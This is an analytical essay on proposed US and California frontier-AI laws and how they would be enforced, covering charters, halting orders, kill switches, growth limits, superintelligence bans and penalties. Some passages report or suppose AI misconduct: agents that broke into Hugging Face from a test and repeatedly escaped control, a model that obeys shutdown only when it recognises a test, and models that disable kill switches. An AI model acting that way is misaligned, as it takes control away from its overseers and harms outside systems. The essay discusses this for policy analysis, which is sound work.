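A government can license the company as well as the model. The Sanders-Casar bill would make developers of advanced AI obtain federal charters and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. A developer that broke the rules could lose its charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal has a similar plan, not yet a bill, in which charters would need reapproval every ten years and Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. A charter lets the regulator act against a company between releases, but a regulator may hesitate to revoke one if thousands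 of businesses depend on the company's products.

Licensing works for medicines because regulators know what evidence to ask for. A company gives a drug to some patients and compares their deaths and side effects with those of patients who did not take it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that no comparable evidence exists for advanced AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they think judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model might do. They expect companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

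This is a serious problem for a regulator that approves whatever passes its tests. It is less serious for one that refuses approval whenever the tests cannot settle the question, although that regulator would in effect ban the most capable models. A licensing bill therefore needs to specify what the regulator should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise, officials will have to decide while facing a company that has already spent billions of dollars on the model.

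Approval at release may also come too late. A developer can use an unreleased model for months to write code and design its successor, and during that time somebody could steal it or it could escape. The SAFE AI Act deals with this by having government evaluators inside the companies test a model before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Department would set the safety standards and could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous. (Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal in his AI framework.)

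### Halting orders

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not require approval before release. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those that spend more on AI development, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict training, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The advocacy group ARI complained that this left the decision to release a seriously threatening model with its developer. Hashim and colleagues say Trahan's revision still has no binding federal safety standards.

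The word "imminent" could exclude the cases that worry safety advocates most. Suppose testers find that a model could do little harm itself but could, within a year, design a successor that nobody could control. The company's lawyers could reasonably argue that no catastrophe is imminent. The July bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also defines catastrophic risk much as California does, by deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, might never include a single incident of the required size.

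Anthropic's draft would make a halting order harder to get. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, and no other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts. The department would then have to persuade a judge to issue the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not halting the model.

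American safety law already has two procedures for halting dangerous work. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court to intervene. The mining procedure suits AI better when a model could spread or do damage within hours. A court hearing gives more protection against a mistaken or vindictive order, but a judge who is new to the subject is likely to hesitate, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

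The AI Kill Switch Act would base shutdown orders on incidents rather than forecasts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to report a serious incident within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days, but the largest developers could pay for much longer.

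Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though it might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured tests, but OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and began their attack inside a test. A revision could cover any incident that affects an outside computer, even if it began inside a test.

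A halting order also works only if the company can carry it out. The company can switch off the computers it controls, but not a stolen copy or one that the model has placed elsewhere. The kill-switch requirement helps by making the company prepare a way to shut the model down beforehand, but it doesn't help much if the model can disable it. That is why California's governor has recommended shutdown systems that a company's own AI cannot compromise.

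The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its other rules would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, it would work much like a halting-order law.

### Limits on growth and human oversight of AI research

Some rules would slow recursive self-improvement without singling out a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, and to let an agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

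If AI could produce a better successor every month, a developer could get through twelve generations in a year. Adding a 90-day wait for each generation would lengthen the cycle to about four months and reduce the total to three. Even three generations a year could be faster than people can understand or regulate. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, makes this criticism of Amodei's plan, saying that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

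According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, order companies to keep their models from improving faster than a set rate or to limit inputs such as computing power. Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities because a regulator can count chips and arithmetic operations, but a limit on them weakens as researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a constant limit would still let developers double their effective computing power annually. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but the tests that measure them stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly.

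CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues write would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. If AI agents proposed a thousand changes to a training system each day and one engineer had to approve them all in an eight-hour shift, the engineer would have about 29 seconds for each. For this oversight to be meaningful, CAISI would need to set a maximum rate of change or a minimum number of reviewers, and check that the reviewers sometimes rejected changes.

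Other proposals range from gathering information to prohibition. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision of FRONTIER would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place. In California, the governor has recommended letting the state limit how much computing power a company may devote to AI that does AI research. The recommendation is not law, but Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor has promised to pursue it.

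### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

People could go to prison for up to 20 years under the Sanders-Casar ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. An AI system would qualify if it does, or "can easily be modified to", "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

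The test of human performance could cover models already on sale. The summary does not specify which humans to compare a model with. A model might write software, translate forty languages, draft contracts and solve university mathematics problems, all at least as well as an average adult, who cannot do most of these things. A prosecutor could then say that the ban applies. If the law instead compared the model with the best specialist in each field, it might fall short in several of them and remain legal. The phrase about easy modification widens the test further, since a developer can often improve a model's performance by giving it better tools or more time to work.

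Casar says nobody will lose access to ChatGPT, so the sponsors evidently don't intend the broad reading. Later descriptions of the bill sound somewhat narrower. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes systems that exceed human performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Crowell & Moring instead list several abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secure systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these is enough, some existing models probably qualify, since Anthropic's Claude already writes most of the company's new code and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a system must have all of them, the ban might not cover any existing model.

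A narrow definition has the opposite problem, because a ban based on it may apply only once the AI can no longer be controlled. Miotti, whose group ControlAI promotes the UK bill, describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Suppose a law prohibited only AI of that kind. A regulator tests a model, finds that it obeys shutdown commands, and lets the developer continue. The developer then gives the model more computing power, and it stops obeying. It now meets the definition, but nobody can enforce the law against it. The model may have obeyed earlier only because it recognised the test.

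Legislators can reduce this danger by restricting precursors to superintelligence, as ControlAI's draft does. Suitable precursors might include the ability to automate AI research or to break out of a secure network. A regulator can test for these abilities while people still control the model. Such a rule would also restrict useful products, because a model that can break into networks can help their owners find weak points. A ban could use a computing threshold instead, which would be clearer for developers but would need to fall as methods improved.

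### What delay can and cannot do

Every rule described so far works at least partly by slowing AI companies down. The argument is that companies are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them, so slowing the companies gives safety researchers a chance to catch up. The delay therefore prevents a catastrophe only if researchers learn to control these systems in the extra time.

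Suppose developers would build superintelligence in four years, and a reliable way to control it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty. The chance of having that method in time is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent. Delaying superintelligence by one year raises the chance to 25 per cent. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by six weeks. If that delayed the whole industry by six weeks, the chance would rise by about 0.6 of a percentage point. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a short delay can be worthwhile but far from sufficient.

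The benefit also depends on how people use the time. Safety researchers learn a lot by studying the most capable models, so a halt to all training might slow their work. If they worked at half speed in the example, a year's delay would add 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. A wait after training a new model is better in this respect, because researchers have the model to study. If developers spend the wait making the next model more powerful, much of the benefit disappears.

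Governments can use a delay to write rules and hire staff. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The pause gave a small profession time to settle a fairly specific question. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, so the episode doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster. AI companies also have far more money at stake than those biologists had.

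The Sanders-Casar bill would pause development until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who favoured it could rush weak rules through. The bill would be more robust if it specified what regulators had to be able to do before the pause ended.

Amodei expects great benefits from AI in medicine and science, so a delay may also mean that some people die waiting for treatments they would otherwise have received in time. Someone who thinks a catastrophe extremely unlikely could reasonably oppose a long pause for this reason. But if the risk is as high as the illustrative figures imply, a delay of years is worth accepting, since extinction would also end medical progress.

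### Development moving abroad

Opponents of strict national rules argue that developers would leave for countries without them. Bitcoin mining shows how fast this can happen. China had nearly half the world's mining capacity in the spring of 2021, when it began a crackdown. Its officially measured share fell to zero by July, and the United States soon became the largest mining centre. Worldwide capacity roughly halved but recovered within about half a year, and some miners continued secretly in China.

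Frontier AI developers would find it harder to move than miners, who could ship their machines to almost any place with cheap electricity. A developer needs a very large data centre, specialised networks and several thousand employees, many of whom have families and would rather not leave California. Wiblin argues that companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that California's laws could also apply, with some limits, to companies that do business there. A national law could similarly require companies to comply in order to serve American customers. These obstacles would weaken over several years, because companies could build new data centres and laboratories elsewhere.

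Existing foreign developers would not have to move. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and he argues against stopping partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A stop of several years would use up all of it unless China also stopped, so most of a ban's effect depends on an international agreement. Both the Sanders-Casar and UK bills would direct their governments to seek one. Miotti replies that superintelligence would threaten every country no matter where it was built. That gives China a good reason to want a ban too, but it doesn't make a ban in one country effective.

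### A sudden jump after a pause

A pause on training might not stop companies from buying chips or researchers from inventing better methods. If available computing power doubles every year, and better methods double what developers can do with each unit, effective computing power grows fourfold a year. After a three-year pause, a developer could train its first new model with 64 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, people would have seen several models of intermediate ability and had some warning of what was coming.

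The pause would still have delayed the most powerful model, or at least not brought it forward. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think the abruptness of the change is more dangerous than its timing. They have a point, because many safety problems appear only when a somewhat more capable model behaves unexpectedly, and a pause would prevent people from learning about those problems as well as preventing the danger.

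Legislators could limit the build-up of hardware during the pause. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A pause would also reduce companies' demand for new chips, although they would still want some to run existing models for customers. Research is much harder to limit, since a researcher can develop a better training method on a small computer and keep it until the pause ends.

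A government could also end the pause gradually, for example by using the SAFE AI Act's growth limits. CAISI could allow a fourfold increase, wait for evaluators to study the result, and then decide on the next one. This would prevent a sudden jump only if officials resisted pressure from companies that had spent three years preparing for one.

### Who would control the controllers

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the officials who could shut it down trustworthy. He also fears that if only the richest laboratories could afford to comply with the rules, they would end up writing them and shutting out newcomers. An official with the power to halt models could use it to punish a company that had offended the president, and a government with exclusive control over very capable AI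 could use it against its own citizens.

The worry that licensing shuts out newcomers is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because building a leading model already costs more than most startups can raise, and the revenue and spending thresholds in these proposals exempt small companies. A licence could still protect the current leaders from a company about to join them. There is also some evidence that incumbents want weak supervision more than high barriers to entry. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects those evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

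Hashim thinks Anthropic wanted a judge to approve halting orders because a capricious executive branch had already targeted the company. That fear is understandable, and it applies to every proposal that lets the Commerce Secretary act alone. The mining procedure is a reasonable compromise because the order takes effect at once and a court can cancel it within days. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and emergency powers limited to a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

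A ban on building superintelligence could prevent anyone from using it to concentrate power, but only if the ban also applied to the government. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies that broke the ban would have to surrender their technology to the federal government for destruction. If a future administration kept the technology instead, the ban would have led to the concentration of power that its opponents fear.

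## How a statute becomes an enforced rule

A bill that lets an official halt a dangerous model has no effect until both chambers pass it, a president or governor signs it, and an agency hires people who can enforce it. Companies that oppose the bill and lose at one stage can try again at the next, so advocates have to keep working long after a committee approves it.

### The floor vote and the signature

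Congressional leaders can stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split up their large AI package of June 2026 because as many as eight House committees would have had jurisdiction over a single bill. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the floor. At this stage advocates can press leaders for floor time, tell the sponsor which members are wavering, and read late amendments closely, since changing one definition can exempt most of the companies the sponsor meant to cover.

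A federal bill then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Advocates can try to persuade people he listens to, or to get Congress to attach the measure to a spending or defence bill he needs.

Governors have similar power over state laws. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that California's governor has 30 days after the legislative session ends to sign or veto the bills awaiting his decision, and that those he ignores become law. Legislators can override a veto but have not done so in more than forty years, so campaigning over a bill focuses on the governor during that month.

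### A veto and a second attempt in California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety, be able to switch them off, and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Both chambers passed the bill despite what Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) called an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

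Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a new policy.

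SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom's objection about large models also applies to this law, since it covers only models above a computing threshold and places most of its duties on companies with high revenues. His experts had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. He more likely signed because SB 53 required much less of the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) likewise attributes the earlier veto to the technology industry's objections.

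The bill was cut back further in its last weeks. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists amendments that dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments also ended whistleblower protection for contractors and took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the amended bill and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Three trade groups still opposed it unless the legislature made more changes, including a 60-day period in which companies could correct a breach without penalty.

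Advocates could return so quickly because they had stayed organised. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Nathan Calvin spoke for another SB 1047 co-sponsor in a California State Senate release after the veto, and later worked for Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The legislature already knew the subject, and the governor had publicly promised to act. To get a law passed, however, advocates accepted one with no power to stop anything. Whether that was worthwhile depends on whether California would otherwise have passed something stronger in 2026, which it might have done after the events of that summer.

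### Rules, money and staff

SB 53 could take effect three months after Newsom signed it because it needed few regulations. The federal bills that would set safety standards need many regulations, which can take years to issue. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers the important ones and then publishes a final rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that between 1981 and 2010 the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard.

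Companies can then ask a court to cancel the rule. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over dangerous chemicals in 1976, and the agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome options. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024, even though the danger of asbestos was far better understood than the danger of AI is now.

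AI rules will face similar challenges. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court could end up deciding what a phrase like "meaningful human oversight" means. Disclosure laws can also be challenged on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated free speech rights by making social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar content. An AI developer could argue that a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk also forces speech, though judges may treat required disclosure of facts about safety tests differently.

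Advocates can do a lot after a statute passes, a stage that gets little press coverage. They can help the agency find qualified staff and submit technical comments, which the agency has to take seriously if its rule is to survive in court. They can file briefs when a company sues. They can also lobby for money, because legislatures do not always fund enforcement of the duties they create.

The California legislature's analysis estimated that handling incident reports under SB 53 would cost only the low millions of dollars a year. If the state's Justice Department hired staff to enforce the law, the cost might be in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum, enough to pay for perhaps two lawyers. The state's reporting system was not ready when the law took effect. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told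 company lawyers to use the contact details on the emergency office's website in the meantime.

### When breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *p* be the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, *F* the penalty and *G* what the company gains from the breach. A company that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will obey if

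*p* × *F* > *G*.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the leading developers.

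Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, could gain $100 million by skipping a month of testing that its safety framework requires. The $100 million is a cautious guess, since the developer takes in about $1.7 billion a month.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it | Chance of punishment needed to deter the breach |
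|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes | Impossible, even at 100 per cent |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | 4.4 hours | Impossible, even at 100 per cent |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days | Above 17 per cent |

So the fine in SB 53 cannot deter this breach on its own, and neither could the larger fine that legislators removed. The European fine can deter it only if the developer thinks it has at least a one-in-six chance of paying the maximum. If the developer put that chance at 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, or 5 per cent of its revenue, to deter the breach.

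The size of a penalty under California's SB 53 could depend on how violations are counted. The law does not specify whether a developer that ignores its own framework for a month has broken the law once or thirty times. In 2020 a California court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million under the state's consumer laws over its marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was only $1,250 a violation, but the judge counted about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. Legislators could settle the question for SB 53 by making the penalty grow each day, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

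The chance of detection, *p*, is harder to estimate. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Regulators missed this for years, until researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. An AI developer has more ways to hide a skipped test, because testing happens inside the company, where outsiders can't measure it. Whistleblowers, auditors with full access and embedded inspectors all raise *p*, and raising *p* from 5 to 20 per cent deters as much as quadrupling the fine.

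### What fines leave out

A court order can cost a company much more than a fine. If a judge forbids a developer to release a model until it fixes its testing, the developer loses the revenue it broke the law to get. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Because these orders take away the gain from breaking the law, their effect depends less on the company's size than a fine's does.

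Customers and investors may also punish a company, but this depends on whom it harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. When Karpoff and others studied companies that broke environmental laws, they found almost no loss beyond the legal costs. Investors avoid a company that lies to them, but mostly don't mind if its pollution harms other people. A developer that endangers the public is more like the polluter, unless its customers fear that they will be harmed next, for example by a break-in.

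Criminal penalties work differently because a company cannot serve a prison sentence for its managers. An American court sentenced one Volkswagen manager to seven years in prison. WLRN reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow civil or criminal penalties for companies that defied the government. The Sanders-Casar ban includes prison terms. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when the rule concerns something as vague as an unreasonable risk. Prison is a more realistic threat for lying to an inspector or ignoring an order to halt.

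### The first investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can request documents and information, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It usually starts by requesting information, and it can fine a company for misleading answers even if it finds nothing else wrong. Its record with other technology laws suggests that fines will be slow to come. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later.

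The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was an early test of SB 53. OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported, but the Midas Project could not take the dispute to court. The act lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation but gives nobody else a private right to sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Outside groups can only give the attorney general evidence and put public pressure on the office to act.

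California acted faster after the Hugging Face breach, but it used older laws. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed its role. They complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and later served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

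CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that California's suit against OpenAI was the first by any state over the AI cyberattacks. The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that the company's unsafe testing was a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

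Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the judge counted only the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. His more serious demands are that the court order the company to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) puts these demands at the centre of the case. A victory could therefore achieve more than SB 53's fines, but it would come only after a breach had happened, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI would have to design the remedy.

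### Slow rules and fast models

The stricter duties mostly start late. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, and California's registration rule for auditors begins in 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. If the president signed it in July 2027, its main rules would begin in January 2029.

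METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks that leading models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 was faster, and Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time nearer four months on a stricter version of the measure. Over an 18-month wait, tasks would become about six times as long at the seven-month rate and 23 times as long at the four-month rate. At the faster rate, if leading models could do a day's work when Congress passed the law, they could do a month's work before most of it applied. These trends may not last, but legislators would be unwise to count on a slowdown.

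Some of the wait is necessary, because an agency that had to approve models the day after a bill passed would have no standards or staff and would probably approve everything or nothing. But some duties could start sooner. Congress could immediately require developers to follow their existing safety plans and report incidents while the agency wrote its standards. It could also give the agency money to start hiring before the duties began. The SAFE AI Act takes a similar approach with its emergency halting orders.

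### Which government's law applies

Congress decides how far federal law overrides state law. It can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The choice also affects enforcement. Under a floor, a developer may face action from the attorney general of every state that has its own law. Under a ceiling, it faces only federal officials, and if the president tells them to leave the industry alone, there is little risk of enforcement.

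Companies argue that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive and contradictory. This is a fair concern about AI products in general, but it is weaker for frontier safety, where New York and Illinois largely copied California. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 also lets the state accept a report made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of one made under its own. California itself favors uniform rules where its own authority is at stake, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier developers.

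The industry's allies have tried several ways to block state AI laws. After the Senate rejected a moratorium in July 2025, the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might override such laws by regulation. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an inconsistent and costly compliance regime. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

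Congress then came closer to a ceiling on state rules in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a package that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the package would have made the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal law. States would have kept their general consumer protection laws, the kind Bonta used against OpenAI.

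By December, none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The summer's incidents made it harder to argue that states should stand aside, and the midterms strengthened the states' position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which gives them more officials who might bring cases like Bonta's.

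AP found that lawmakers still disagreed about preemption, and any bill that Trump signs will need Republican support. The industry wants preemption most, so it is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for federal safety standards. This trade could reduce risk if the federal law were much stronger than the state laws and officials were willing to enforce it. If the federal rules would take 18 months to start, advocates should at least insist that the state laws stay in force until then.

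### The White House accord

The one-page accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 avoids nearly all of these delays. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of protection, including internal controls to stop models from accessing systems without permission, an internal team to check those controls, and an independent external auditor. A board committee is supposed to review the company's compliance.

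On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company's board committee "will aim" to meet by 31 January too. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a full year before Illinois requires any.

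The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, so *F* in Becker's formula is close to zero, although Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Shortly after the signing, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing published by then gave the new task force a role in enforcing the accord. Each company can also choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines, so it could keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow review before the December deadline.

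A public promise can still have legal consequences. Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, can also sue companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might therefore face a lawsuit, while one that openly withdrew from the accord probably would not. Advocates can make the accord more useful by publishing each company's auditor, the audit's scope and any missed dates. If the accord works, it will also train auditors who could work under a later law. If companies ignore it, that will be good evidence that a binding law is needed.

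### Capture and premature rules

A regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises, which political scientists call capture. Officials depend on companies for information, meet their staff every week and may hope to work for them later, so capture seldom involves bribery. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. A House investigation found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

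The risk is probably worse for frontier AI, because few people outside the companies understand the models and the companies pay far more than any government. California, the state that regulates them most, also needs their money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so needing the companies' money does not always stop a state from acting against them. It helps that California voters elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and that other states can act if California won't.

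The July FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate. These assessors' dependence on a few large clients seems a more serious danger than a shortage of assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the opinion newsletter *Amuse on X*, argues that a shortage could delay a new competitor until it ran out of money. But the requirement applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so it would not affect a typical startup. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office check every year whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent.

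Dean Ball worries that early law will lock in the wrong rules, as happened with a federal privacy law of 1986. Storage was expensive then, so Congress assumed that people had abandoned any email left on a server for more than 180 days, and let the police obtain it without a warrant. The rule stayed in the statute long after people began keeping their email for decades. A computing threshold could become outdated in the same way if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power. The experts who advised Newsom cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer that can build influential and potentially risky models.

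If legislators wait, companies will establish practices and spend money on the assumption that no law is coming. Legislators can instead pass rules early and make them easier to change. SB 53 counts the computing used to refine a model as well as to train it, and has the Department of Technology review its definitions every year. However, the department can only recommend changes. The legislature still has to pass them, and the industry can lobby against them.

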